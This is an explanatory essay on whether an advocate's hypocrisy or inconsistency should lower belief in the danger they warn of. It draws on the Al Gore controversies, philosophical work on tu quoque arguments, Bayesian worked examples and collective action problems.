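# Hypocrisy and credibility in warnings of long-term catastrophe

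## What does it mean to call someone who warns of a danger a hypocrite?

Critics often tell people who warn of large, slow dangers that they do not live as if they believed their own warnings. Beck (2023), in *Climate hypocrisy and environmental integrity*, traces this accusation in the climate change dispute back to 1993, when the radio host Rush Limbaugh accused Al Gore, then US vice president, of hypocrisy over his consumption habits. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now face a version of this accusation because they warn that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe but continue to build it.

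Al Gore is still the standard example. In February 2007, the day after his film about global warming, *An Inconvenient Truth*, won an Academy Award, the Tennessee Center for Policy Research, a free-market think tank in Nashville, put out a press release about his house titled *Al Gore's Personal Energy Use Is His Own "Inconvenient Truth"* (2007). ABC News's *Al Gore's 'Inconvenient Truth'?* (2007) reported that the 20-room home and its pool house had used nearly 221,000 kilowatt-hours in 2006, more than 20 times the national household average of 10,656. Drew Johnson, the think tank's president, told the network that he would not have cared about anyone else's bills, but that Gore "tells other people how to live and he's not following his own rules". Critics also pointed to his air travel. Scientific American's *The Truth about Hypocrisy* opens by contrasting Gore's appeals to cut carbon with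 his regular flights by private jet.

The figures were roughly right. The fact-checking site Snopes noted that the Associated Press had reviewed the bills itself and found usage more than 12 times that of a typical household in the area. The house was also about four times the size of an average new American home, both Gores worked from it, and they paid an extra $432 a month to get some of their electricity from renewable sources. After renovations, consumption fell by 11 percent the next summer, while most Nashville homes used 20 to 30 percent more in a heat wave. The improvement did not last, if Johnson (2017) is right. In *Al Gore's Inconvenient Reality*, a report for an advocacy group, Gore's old accuser counted 230,889 kilowatt-hours over twelve months, about 21 times the average, including 66,159 to heat the pool.

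Whether any of this contradicted Gore's advice depends on what the advice was. His spokeswoman told ABC News that he had asked families to work out their carbon footprint and "take steps to reduce and offset it", and that the Gores bought offsets (payments for emission cuts elsewhere) to bring their own down to zero. But the Tennessee Center for Policy Research said the film called on Americans to use less electricity at home. Offsets, if they work, satisfy the advice as the spokeswoman described it, but not as the think tank did.

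### Inconsistency, hypocrisy and insincerity

Inconsistency is a mismatch between what a person says should be done and what that person does, whatever the cause. Hypocrisy is inconsistency combined with a false claim or impression of being better, or more committed, than one is. Insincerity is asserting what one does not believe. People move from one of these ideas to another within a single sentence, though it is easy to find cases of one without another.

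Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, imagines a father who smokes but tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive. The father is inconsistent, but he may be sincere, and if he is addicted, he knows better than most people what he is talking about. In the strict sense, he is a hypocrite only if he hides his cigarettes or pretends to have mastered the habit. Aikin uses the word a little more loosely, but he also holds that hypocrites must present themselves as models of what they propose, and he would excuse a vegetarian who gives in once to a plate of ribs at the world's greatest barbecue. In another of his examples, a father sends a small child to bed at 7:30 but stays up late himself, which only appears inconsistent because adults need less sleep.

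A person can sincerely believe in a danger and still be a hypocrite about it. Beck defines hypocrisy as the dissimulation of virtue and gives the example of a woman who regularly drives a petrol car and posts a picture of herself on a bicycle. Posting it is hypocritical if she wants her friends to take her for a regular cyclist, even if she sincerely thinks that cars damage the climate, but not if she merely likes the picture. Conversely, a campaigner might privately think a danger is invented, but warn of it for a salary and take the train everywhere to keep up appearances. He is insincere, but anyone who checked only whether his travel matched his words would find nothing wrong.

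Philosophers have not settled on one account of hypocrisy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes a long tradition that ties hypocrisy to pretence from another that ties it to applying standards to others that one does not apply to oneself. Isserow and Klein (2017), in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, propose that hypocrites are people who have undermined, in any of several ways, their own claim to moral authority. They accept that a mismatch between words and conduct is not enough to make someone a hypocrite, because people change their minds and people are weak.

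Ordinary speakers use the word less strictly. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013), in *Hypocrisy*, gave psychology students at an American university short scenarios and asked whether the person in each was a hypocrite. One described a teacher who smokes but advises his students not to. When he was open about his smoking, 38.9 percent called him a hypocrite, compared with 71.4 percent when he kept quiet about it and 90.3 percent when he lied. Openness helped much less in another scenario, where 72.7 percent applied the word to a woman who said that premarital sex was wrong but made no secret of having it. Many people who call someone a hypocrite therefore mean only that the person is inconsistent.

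However, people may call someone a hypocrite without thinking badly of them. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) found that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about their own conduct, and that people did not think badly of those who admitted to doing what they condemned.

Testimony is evidence that consists of someone's word, as opposed to data or arguments that a listener can check without trusting the speaker. Credibility can mean either how much a speaker deserves to be believed, based on competence and honesty, or how much an audience actually believes the speaker. If the smoking father's son stops listening to him, the father loses credibility in the second sense, but he still deserves to be believed about addiction as much as he did before.

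### Four complaints under one word

Critics cite Gore's electricity bill as evidence that his private life does not match his advice. The British actress Emma Thompson drew the same complaint in April 2019, when she joined an Extinction Rebellion protest in London and the *Daily Mail* reported that she had flown 5,400 miles to be there. Bennet Francis, who discusses her case in an article republished by the University of Reading, asks whether she did anything worse than the millions of others who take long flights every year. She probably did not, but she was singled out because she had publicly called for action on climate change.

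A different complaint is that the advocate helps to cause the danger, whether or not they have told others how to live. The writer Peter Schweizer attacked the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky for his investments, and in Aikin's version of the charge, the portfolio is full of the oil companies and military contractors that Chomsky condemns. Schweizer reports that Chomsky replied by asking whether he should live in a cabin in Montana. That is a fair question from someone with a pension, but it would be odd from the head of an oil company, who contributes a great deal to the danger and could stop without leaving modern life. Complaints of this kind should therefore carry more weight the larger the speaker's share in the danger, and a household's share in global emissions is minute.

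The charge can also be about profit. In 2009, Representative Marsha Blackburn and other conservative critics argued that Al Gore stood to gain personally from the energy and climate bills he was urging Congress to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is Al Gore the world’s first carbon billionaire?* (2009). Blackburn had raised this with him at a House hearing that April, where she pointed out that he was a partner in the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, according to NDTV's *Will Al Gore be a carbon billionaire*. The Nation's *The Nefarious Al Gore* quoted her wish that "no suspicion or shadow fall on the foremost advocates" of the legislation. Senator James Inhofe had made a similar point about companies at a hearing two years earlier. He said that each of five firms that had testified for climate action stood to gain millions, or in a couple of cases billions, from limits on carbon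 dioxide, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Vice President Al Gore's Perspective on Global Warming* (2011).

The complaint about Gore's profits involves no inconsistency. A man who believes that the world must give up fossil fuels and invests in the alternatives is acting on his belief. The investments give him a motive to exaggerate, and a listener can reasonably want to know about that. But this is close to the reverse of the complaint about his electricity bill, which is that he acts as if he did not believe the warning.

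The remaining complaint is that the advocate declares an emergency and then acts slowly. Its usual targets are governments and firms, which Beck thinks can be hypocrites in their own right if they have collective ways of making decisions. Francis's example is the British government before the 2021 Glasgow climate summit. It claimed to lead the world and pressed other countries to phase out coal, but declined to overrule plans for Britain's first new coal mine in 30 years. He regards this as worse than Thompson's flight because a government has power over other people's conduct and this one was exempting itself from the standard it urged on others. The accusers here are also different, since Greta Thunberg and other student activists, who regularly accuse political leaders of setting distant targets and failing to take immediate steps, believe in the danger at least as firmly as those leaders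 do. *Why Don't You Act Like You Believe It?* (2018), a study of how people invoke hypocrisy in the climate debate, found both opponents and supporters of climate action doing so.

### Danger, standing and remedy

Critics who make the same complaint can draw different conclusions from it. Sometimes the conclusion is about the danger itself. In an example Beck wrote to show the pattern, a critic notes an activist's unsustainable life and infers that climate change "must not be that bad (if it exists at all)". The Christian Science Monitor's *Al Gore debunks global warming by using a lot of electricity* parodied the same inference, announcing that a think tank's figures on electricity use at Gore's house had proved climate change a hoax. The joke works because a utility bill contains no information about the atmosphere. Johnson himself made a narrower point to ABC News in 2007, when he objected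 to Gore's telling other people how to live.

That objection is about the speaker's right to lecture. The son in Aikin's example denies that his father has this right, but he never denies that smoking is harmful. Isserow and Klein argue that a person has to be in a position to condemn someone, and that being guilty of the same fault can take a person out of that position. A preface such as "do as I say and not as I do" softens the problem because the speaker gives up part of the claim to authority. Reporting a danger requires no such position. A father who has lost the standing to scold can still pass on what his doctor told him about his lungs. Much of the trouble in public disputes arises because advocates usually do both at once, as Gore did when he made a film that presented the evidence for warming and also asked Americans to change their habits.

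Other critics target the proposed remedy. Schweizer asked how liberal prescriptions could "work for the rest of us" if they did not work for the people who wrote them. This is a serious argument, because if someone with plenty of money and every reason to follow a plan does not follow it, the plan may be too demanding for anybody. But an advocate may have more than one plan. Gore asked households to reduce and offset their emissions, and he also asked Congress to pass a law capping emissions from major industries. His electricity consumption might count against the household advice, but it has very little bearing on a law that would apply to everyone whether or not they wanted to comply.

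### Why distant dangers attract the charge

A fire officer who smoked in bed would embarrass the service, but nobody would conclude that houses do not burn, because people have seen burnt houses and insurers have counted them. A long-term catastrophe is years or decades away, so the person who warns of it cannot soon be proved right or wrong. Listeners also have few past cases, or none, to compare it with, so most of them rely on testimony.

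Viewers of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works hearing in March 2007 could understand the Gore family's electricity bill much more easily than they could judge the claims about polar ice. Senator Barbara Boxer, the chair, quoted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as saying that losses from the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica had very likely contributed to rising seas. A few minutes later Inhofe cited a 2005 paper in the journal *Science* that, by his account, found Antarctica's ice mass to be growing. Viewers could not measure the ice themselves, and reading both documents would not have helped most of them much, since, as Aikin observes, bad arguments easily pass for good ones among people who do not know a field.

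People understandably look to conduct for clues about whether a speaker is competent and honest. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reports that audiences judge climate researchers partly by how much energy they use at home. But conduct is only an indirect clue. Gore relayed what scientists had told him and did not measure the ice himself, so his habits are at best evidence of whether he believed them.

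Listeners may also have their own reasons to focus on the messenger. Heeding a warning about the distant future usually means giving something up now. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy*, a psychology paper, hypothesizes that people are most likely to point out others' inconsistency when they are trying to dismiss a threat to themselves, such as an attempt to control them or an unflattering comparison.

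For many of these dangers, evidence of hypocrisy is always easy to find because so many people contribute to the harm. Someone who warns against smoking can quit, but someone who warns against fossil fuels still has to eat, heat a home and get to meetings in an economy that runs on them, so almost any climate advocate will be caught doing something that contributes to the problem. Beck notes that critics often do not even allege that their target consumes more than the usual amount. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben reported that hired photographers followed him and published pictures of him with plastic bags from a shopping trip.

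## Does an advocate's inconsistency give any reason to doubt the danger?

A photograph of Bill McKibben with a plastic bag is evidence about how he shops. To use it as evidence against the danger he warns of, a critic needs at least one more premise, which critics usually leave the audience to supply. Some of the possible premises are plainly false. Others give a listener a real reason for doubt, though normally a small one. The strength of that reason depends mostly on how often people who sincerely believe in the danger behave the same way.

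### The argument and where it fails

Answering a claim by pointing out that the speaker does not act on it has a Latin name, *tu quoque* ("you too"). In its bluntest form, the argument against Gore runs:

1. Gore says that people should cut their emissions because the climate is warming dangerously.
2. Gore does not cut his own emissions.
3. Therefore, the climate is not warming dangerously.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the climate does not depend on whether Gore sets a good example. If a campaigner who never flies makes the same claim on the same evidence, premise 2 is false of her and the argument does not apply. But because she and Gore are making the same claim, either both are right or both are wrong.

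Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, called this form of the argument a blatant fallacy but doubted that many people reason so crudely. She was puzzled that even philosophers who know the fallacy well feel something close to rage when someone lectures them on a rule he breaks himself. So she proposed a more plausible reading, in which a speaker who does not follow his own principle does not take it seriously, and others therefore need not take his advocacy seriously. On this reading, any reason they have to follow the principle must, for now, come from somewhere other than him.

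One of Govier's examples comes from Calgary, where outdoor workers for the city struck for seven weeks in 1978 and settled for a raise of about 8 percent. The aldermen had told them that wages had to stay low to control inflation. A year later the aldermen voted themselves a 48 percent raise. The workers were furious, but they could be furious without believing that inflation was harmless. On Govier's reading, they had only stopped accepting the argument from those aldermen.

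On this reading, listeners disregard the speaker's word but keep the rest of the evidence, which is reasonable if they distrust the speaker. The philosopher David Hitchcock goes further in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, which concerns the wider family of arguments that target the speaker. He argues that a fallacy must be a move that is always mistaken, and concludes that there is no ad hominem fallacy because attacks on a speaker are sometimes legitimate.

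### Sincerity and competence

Aikin builds on Govier's reading to work out when an argument from hypocrisy has force. In one version, a critic challenges the speaker's sincerity on the principle that actions speak louder than words. The critic reasons that someone who fails to act on his own advice probably does not believe it or the reasons he gives for it, and that an authority who does not hold the opinion he is giving is no use as an authority. This supports the conclusion that the listener should not defer to the speaker, which is much weaker than the conclusion that the speaker is wrong.

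Inconsistency gives reason to doubt a speaker's sincerity only if the speaker's circumstances resemble those the advice is meant for, the lapse is a habit, and it happens at about the time of the advice. Aikin imagines a man who argues that God does not exist, and a critic who replies that he cannot mean it because he was once an altar boy. If that was thirty years ago, the man has changed his mind. Similarly, flights that a campaigner took before she had read about the climate do not show that her warnings are insincere.

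Gore's air travel and electricity use were regular and current, so they pass these tests, but the principle itself is weak. Aikin writes that a person with a stable habit of ignoring her own proposals is truly insincere. Yet his father, who smokes, has such a habit, and later in the paper Aikin presumes that the father does believe he should not smoke. A habit is better treated as evidence of insincerity, and that evidence can be strong in one case and very weak in another.

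Another version is an attack on the speaker's competence. The father warns his son about cigarettes, and the son replies that his father drinks too much and chases women. The father's deeds don't contradict his words, but he has a poor record of taking advice about how to live, and the son might reasonably ask someone else. Aikin thinks this reply works only where the failing and the advice belong to the same area. He finds it a stretch to dismiss what William Bennett, the former US drug czar, wrote about honesty and loyalty because Bennett gambled.

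The skills needed to judge a danger and to act on it in one's own life overlap even less when the danger is physical. Judging whether an ice sheet is losing mass takes knowledge of glaciology, and a good glaciologist can be bad at running an economical household.

An obvious objection to both versions is that advocates usually give arguments, and an argument does not get worse because the person making it is a fraud. Aikin replies that inconsistency is "meta evidence", or evidence about the quality of someone's evidence. An insincere speaker may have picked the favourable studies and left out the standard objections. That is a fair reason to look for what the speaker left out, but it does not show what the listener will find. Aikin also concedes that the son would be badly served by ignoring his father, and that such attacks penalise people socially for having views at all.

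### The impracticable remedy, and "tu quoque judo"

Peter Schweizer argues that a plan is probably too demanding if the people who propose it do not follow it. The argument works best if they are sincere, since people who believe in a plan have the strongest motive to follow it. Aikin traces the argument to the principle that nobody has a duty to do what cannot be done, known as "ought implies can".

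Even if an advocate's inconsistency shows that the proposed remedy won't work, it gives no reason to doubt the danger.

An advocate's failure to follow his own plan does not always count against the plan, because a group can sometimes do what one person cannot. Aikin compares Gore to a passenger during a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they will overpower him, but a passenger who tries it alone will be shot. A passenger who says "we should all rush him" but stays in his seat is not a hypocrite, and his staying there does not show that the plan is bad.

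Aikin then argues that a charge of hypocrisy can support the advocate's case, a counter-move he calls "tu quoque judo" because it uses the opponent's momentum. A father who thinks he should stop smoking but does not is a textbook case of addiction, so a son who points this out supports his father's claim that smoking is addictive.

Aikin applied the move to Gore at greater length in *The Significance of Al Gore's Purported Hypocrisy* (2009), a comment in the journal *Environmental Ethics*. The book version of *An Inconvenient Truth* closes with advice on what "you personally can do", including using less energy at home and flying less. The Competitive Enterprise Institute ran commercials about Gore's flights, asking in one whether he was "walking the walk", and critics sent many letters to his hometown newspaper.

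Aikin observes that critics who accuse Gore of hypocrisy leave their conclusion unstated. They may mean that Gore's advice or the theory of global warming is wrong, but neither claim follows from anything about Gore. Or they may mean that Gore should explain himself or apologise. That changes the subject, and his defenders will waste their time on his honour while nobody discusses global warming. Aikin thinks Gore should answer the charge with "Exactly!", because if a man with every motive and resource to avoid it cannot, his failure shows how much the whole system has to change.

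Pointing out an advocate's inconsistency proves less than it seems to. If a father who smokes warns his child not to, his smoking is evidence that cigarettes are addictive, but it has no bearing on whether they cause cancer. Similarly, Al Gore's flights may show that low-carbon living is hard in the United States, but they are not evidence about whether the planet is warming.

The "Exactly!" reply also depends on the speaker having no practical way to avoid the behaviour being criticized. That is plausible for a lecturer with engagements in several countries, but less so for the owner of a heated pool. If Gore could not follow his own household advice, the critics were right that it was too demanding. Answering "Exactly!" therefore means giving up that part of his programme to strengthen the case for laws and new technology.

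Some failures cannot be used as evidence for the advocate's position. Scientific American's example is Eliot Spitzer, who prosecuted prostitution rings as New York's attorney general and later turned out to be a client of one.

### A worked example

Bayesian reasoning helps to quantify how much an inconsistency should matter. It treats a person's confidence in a claim as a probability that changes with new evidence. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use this approach to study how a speaker's reliability and an argument's content combine. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

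In this invented example, a listener gives a danger a 10 percent chance of being real before hearing any warning (the prior). A speaker then warns of the danger. Before the warning, the listener thought this speaker was 70 percent likely to be sincere. Sincere speakers have an 80 percent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 20 percent chance if it is not. Insincere speakers have other reasons for talking, and their chance of warning is 60 percent either way.

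Now imagine 10,000 such situations. The danger is real in 1,000 of them, where 560 of the 700 sincere speakers give a warning and so do 180 of the 300 insincere ones. In the 9,000 situations without any danger, 1,260 of the 6,300 sincere speakers and 1,620 of the 2,700 insincere ones warn anyway. That makes 3,620 warnings, and the danger is real behind 740 of them. The warning has therefore raised the listener's belief from 10 percent to about 20.4 percent. (The likelihood ratio is 0.74 divided by 0.32, or about 2.3.)

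Next, the listener learns that the speaker does not live by the warning. Suppose 80 percent of sincere speakers and 95 percent of insincere ones are inconsistent in this way, whether or not the danger is real. The listener should now count only the warnings from inconsistent speakers. The last column of the table repeats the count, assuming that only 20 percent of sincere speakers are inconsistent.

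| | All who warn | Inconsistent, if 80% of sincere speakers are | Inconsistent, if 20% of sincere speakers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger real, speaker sincere | 560 | 448 | 112 |
| Danger real, speaker insincere | 180 | 171 | 171 |
| No danger, speaker sincere | 1,260 | 1,008 | 252 |
| No danger, speaker insincere | 1,620 | 1,539 | 1,539 |
| Chance that the danger is real | 20.4% | 19.6% | 13.6% |

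Learning that an advocate is inconsistent lowers belief in the danger by less than one percentage point if nearly everyone is inconsistent, but it removes about two thirds of the belief the warning had added if sincere people seldom are. The difference comes entirely from how sincere speakers behave, since insincere speakers behave the same way in both columns.

The warning had already reduced trust in the speaker somewhat. Sincere people make up 70 percent of all speakers but only about half of the 3,620 who warn, because they seldom warn of something so unlikely. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, participants likewise revised their view of a source that had supported an unlikely hypothesis.

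### How low belief can go

After the warning, a listener certain that the speaker was sincere would put the probability of the danger at about 31 percent (560 out of 1,820). A listener certain that the speaker was insincere would stay at 10 percent (180 out of 1,800), because insincere speakers in the example warn equally often whether or not the danger is real. Evidence about the speaker's conduct can only move belief between these two figures, so at worst the inconsistency returns the listener to the prior of 10 percent. A critic needs a different model to argue that a warning from a campaigner who flies makes the danger less likely than if she had kept quiet.

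This would change if insincere speakers gave warnings more often when there was no danger. A seller of worthless cures, for example, might prefer to warn of imaginary diseases because real ones would kill his customers and expose him. If insincere speakers warned with probability 0.8 when there was no danger and 0.4 when there was, the inconsistency in the last column would lower belief in the danger to about 8.9 percent, below where it started. Hahn and colleagues make the same point about known liars, whose statements lead a listener to think the opposite more likely. But such a liar has to know the truth, or at least make statements that reliably tend to be false. Someone who would say the same thing whatever the facts gives no information either way.

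Belief in the danger could also fall below the prior if the speaker had inspected the danger personally. An engineer who warns that a dam is about to fail, and then moves her children into a house beneath it, gives her neighbours some evidence that the dam is safe, because she has inspected it and they have not. Most advocates, including Gore, have not personally inspected the danger they warn about.

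All of this depends on how much the listener trusted the speaker to begin with. Someone who started with a 0.3 chance of sincerity instead of 0.7 would put the probability of the danger at only about 13 percent after hearing the same warning. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that such differences in initial trust can make people's beliefs diverge on shared evidence, even when their existing views about the question do not bias how they read it. Gore's admirers and critics can therefore read about the same electricity bill and end up further apart without either side reasoning badly, though at least one side may be using inaccurate probabilities.

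### How often would a sincere believer do the same?

The answer therefore depends on whether a given case looks more like the 80 percent column or the 20 percent column. The economist Bryan Caplan offers a useful test in *You Don't Believe You!*, where he uses "hypocrisy" for what this report calls inconsistency. He distinguishes conduct that clashes with a person's moral views from conduct that clashes with their factual views. A meat-eater who says that everyone has a duty to be vegan is probably just weak-willed. But if he says that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier, it is hard to explain why he eats steak unless he does not believe what he says.

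A warning of catastrophe is a factual claim, but Caplan's test does not put climate advocates who fly in the worse category, because his example depends on self-interest. Tastier, cheaper food is good for the person who eats it, so a believer would choose it for his own sake. A believer in global warming gains almost nothing by giving up a flight, since the climate he lives in will be the same. His reason for staying at home is mainly moral, and people often neglect moral reasons. It would be different if he announced that a particular beach would be under water in ten years and then spent his savings on a house there, because that loss would be his own.

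Caplan adds that people lose little credibility through ordinary inconsistency, since everyone has low standards and countless chances to break them. Conduct is seriously discrediting only if it is worse than the typical person's or comes from someone with a record of living up to difficult principles. If a man has gone without meat, alcohol and a car for thirty years on grounds of conscience, but happily flies every month while calling flying wrong, it is reasonable to wonder whether he really believes that.

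In *The Argument from Hypocrisy*, Caplan gives the best case for drawing a broader conclusion. If many people say that something is wrong and almost all of them do it, he argues, they probably do not believe what they say, because moral beliefs have some effect on conduct and few people knowingly act like villains. His example is people who say that we must give all our surplus wealth to the poor. If they give only 3 percent of theirs, few of them can be convinced of their own position. And since people are biased towards their own side's arguments, a view that its own supporters cannot make themselves believe is probably false.

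Applied to climate change, this argument would draw on the flights of millions of believers, which would be stronger evidence than Gore's behavior alone. It has some force against a claim such as "flying is gravely wrong", where there is little evidence besides what people find convincing on reflection, but much less against "the ice sheets are shrinking", where the supporters' conviction was never the main evidence. In his postscript, Caplan points to the cases where the argument should work best, those of people who keep doing things that they say will be punished with eternal suffering. Sinners would suffer that punishment personally, so they can't use the excuse that one person's restraint makes no difference.

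### Evidence that anyone can check

Suppose that the listener in the worked example can also read measurements that are 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Those measurements alone raise the listener's probability that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 69 percent. If the speaker was only passing on what the measurements show, the listener can leave the speaker and his inconsistency out of the calculation, because the measurements are the same whoever quotes them. Caplan thinks that inconsistency nearly always discredits a speaker at least slightly, but he makes an exception for statements that a listener can verify independently.

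In practice, few listeners can do all of the checking, and someone who reads only the measurements an advocate has chosen is still trusting the advocate not to cherry-pick. Guarding against that requires finding the measurements the advocate left out, or someone who knows them, and research into the advocate's travel is no substitute.

### Many witnesses

Listeners who depend on testimony can still hear from more than one person, which matters a great deal if the witnesses are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats witnesses as independent when each one's report depends on the fact it concerns and is unaffected by what the others report. The likelihood ratios of such witnesses multiply. If five independent speakers, each like the one in the worked example, all warn of the danger, a listener's belief in it rises from 10 percent to about 88 percent.

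If the listener then learns that one of the five is a fraud whose warning is no evidence of danger, belief drops to about 76 percent. If all five turn out to be inconsistent, in a world where 80 percent of sincere speakers are, belief is still about 85 percent. The same warning from one consistent speaker would have brought belief to about 27 percent. Anyone who wants to know whether a danger is real should therefore spend more time counting independent witnesses than investigating the habits of the most famous one.

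Additional warnings raise belief much less if the witnesses copy each other. Five newspapers that print the same press release count as one witness, so belief stays at 20.4 percent. A shared motive, like the one Senator Inhofe saw in the five firms that testified for climate action, weakens the combined evidence in a different way. Suppose five speakers are either all sincere or all insincere, with the same chances of 0.7 and 0.3, but each still decides separately whether to warn. Their five warnings then raise belief to only about 54 percent.

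When witnesses share a motive, each one's conduct also affects the credibility of the rest. If sincere speakers are seldom inconsistent, finding that one of these five is inconsistent lowers belief from 54 percent to about 25 percent, because it suggests that the whole group is insincere. With five independent witnesses, belief would fall only from 88 percent to about 82 percent. So critics who judge a whole movement by one advocate's conduct are assuming, usually without defending it, that its members share a motive.

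### Does failure make the warning graver?

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who writes about the limits to growth, thinks an advocate's apparent hypocrisy can be a reason to take the danger more seriously. In his 2021 blog post *Credibility from Apparent Hypocrisy*, he asks whether a warning isn't more severe if even the people who understand the danger cannot stop contributing to it.

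He uses himself as evidence. By his own calculation, he uses several times less energy and resources than the average American in most categories, but he knows that he should be vegan and has gradually gone back to eating chicken. In May 2021 he flew to see his mother and sister, which undid much of what he had saved elsewhere that year. He also intends to claim Social Security at 62, although he thinks it depends on growth that cannot last. This may not be inconsistent, since someone who expected the program to fail would have reason to collect early. He asks what chance a whole society has of accepting real sacrifices if someone as frightened as he is cannot bring himself to do everything he could.

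Murphy says he is sure of his own sincerity. His readers cannot observe this directly, so for them his lapses remain weak evidence that he does not mean what he says. One reader commented that sincerity is overrated, because sincere people have said many false things and only the evidence can settle the matter. Murphy granted the point, though he feared that evidence does not persuade large parts of the public.

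An argument is also suspicious when good and bad conduct both help the speaker. Murphy claims some credibility for his low consumption and more for his failures to lower it further. But if conduct supports a claim, its absence has to count at least a little against that claim. Murphy can keep both points only if they support different claims. His low consumption is evidence that he is sincere, and his failures to lower it further are evidence that change is hard, but those failures are not evidence about whether resources are running out.

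But a catastrophe needs both a real hazard and a failure to deal with it, and this is where Murphy has a point. If the listener who puts the chance of a real hazard at 20.4 percent after the warning also gives society an even chance of failing to act on a real one, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent. The listener then learns that the speaker is inconsistent, as most sincere people are, and lowers his belief in the hazard to 19.6 percent. If he also decides that change must be harder than he thought, and raises the chance of failure from 50 to 70 percent, the chance of catastrophe rises to almost 14 percent. He can therefore rationally become slightly less sure of the hazard and more worried about the outcome.

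This works only if the speaker is probably sincere, because a fraud's failure to change doesn't show how hard change is. If sincere people seldom behave this way, the listener's belief in the hazard falls to 13.6 percent, they have little reason to revise the 50 percent chance of failure, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 7 percent.

How much the listener should revise that chance also depends on whether the remedy is voluntary. Murphy acknowledges that part of his difficulty is standing apart from everyone else, and that he would find it easier to give up meat and flights if they were rare and expensive. Another commenter on his post noted that governments had just changed the behaviour of whole populations during the Covid-19 pandemic. Murphy's trip to see his family is a reason to doubt that people will stop flying because someone asks them to, but it is weak evidence of what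 they would do if tickets cost ten times as much.

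## Why do people who believe in a danger fail to act on it?

A listener has to know why people fail to act on their beliefs before judging how much an advocate's inconsistency counts against their sincerity. One explanation is insincerity, which predicts that the speaker will skip even easy precautions and lose interest in the danger once nobody is watching or paying. But people may also fail to act because one person's effort would achieve almost nothing, because the act that seems inconsistent helps the cause, or because they have no practical alternative. They may lack willpower, the harm may be far off, or their belief may be too weak or divided to guide their behaviour. These explanations predict different behaviour, so an observer who knows more than a single example of how someone acts can often tell them apart.

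### One person's share

CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) projects that the world will emit about 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026. Our World in Data's *CO₂ emissions per capita* (2026) reports an average of just under five tonnes a person. The United States emits 13 percent of the total, or about 14 tonnes for each of its roughly 345 million people.

An American who cut all 14 tonnes of their annual emissions would lower the world total by one part in 2.7 billion. The world emits that much roughly every hundredth of a second. The projection of the world total is uncertain by about 800 million tonnes, which is what 50 million Americans emit in a year. National figures leave out international flights, so a frequent flyer's true share is larger, but even someone who emitted ten times the American average would account for only one part in 270 million.

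A tiny fraction of an enormous harm can still be serious. The philosopher John Nolt has estimated that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. On that estimate, a 25-mile Sunday drive in a fuel-inefficient car causes someone about six hours of serious harm.

Self-interest gives a believer almost no reason to cut emissions. Suppose, for illustration, that each tonne does $200 of damage, spread evenly over 8.3 billion people. Cutting 14 tonnes a year prevents $2,800 of damage, but the person who makes the cut gets back less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. A selfish believer would do nothing. A believer who cared about strangers as much as about himself would give up a one-tonne flight worth $100 to him, but would still take one worth $1,000.

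This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted, but each gains little or loses by acting alone. *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, by the philosopher Baylor Johnson (2003), illustrates it with herders who share a pasture. If the pasture holds X animals, a herder who adds one gains its full value, 1, and bears only 1/X of the damage, while a herder who removes one loses 1 and gets back only 1/X. Another herder's sheep may also eat the grass she spares. This second problem does not arise with the atmosphere, since, as Johnson concedes, nobody has a reason to emit more because someone else emits less.

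With only two parties, each one's choice can depend on the other's. For example, two countries might burn coal while believing that it will ruin them both. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher is better.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stops, A does better by stopping too (4 against 3). If B continues, A does better by continuing (2 against 0). B is in the same position, so both may go on burning coal although each would stop if the other did. A should stop only if it thinks B is more than two thirds likely to stop, because that is where the average payoffs from stopping and continuing are equal. (AI companies that warn about AI often say something similar about their rivals.)

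If the payoff for continuing while the other country stopped rose from 3 to 5, each country would want to continue even if the other stopped, and a promise would no longer be enough. Both would still gain from a treaty with penalties, since each gets 4 if both stop and 2 if both continue. A country that thought coal harmless would see no point in a promise or a treaty. So the explanation predicts that believers will not stop on their own, but will press for a binding agreement, accept inspections, and keep to the agreement once it is in force. "I'd stop if they did" is easy to say, but hard to believe when the speaker also opposes every rule that would make them stop. A believer can still object to a badly drafted law.

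### When the act helps, or nothing else is available

Al Gore's flights may have prevented more emissions than they caused. In *Credibility from Apparent Hypocrisy*, Tom Murphy compares them to a lever, because a small amount of emissions in one place can offset much more elsewhere. Even a small effect can be enough. If a flight to a lecture emits two tonnes, it breaks even if two people in the audience each emit a tonne less than they otherwise would have. It also breaks even if a law that cuts American emissions by 1 percent, or about 50 million tonnes a year, takes effect just over a second sooner because of it.

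If leverage is the real explanation, the emissions should come from the campaigning. The campaigner should take the train or speak by video where that works as well, and should turn down invitations to places where nobody needs persuading. Leverage can therefore justify the emissions from a lecture tour but not those from a heated pool. However, nobody can measure what a lecture prevented, and the person estimating it usually wants to make the trip, which gives them a reason to overestimate.

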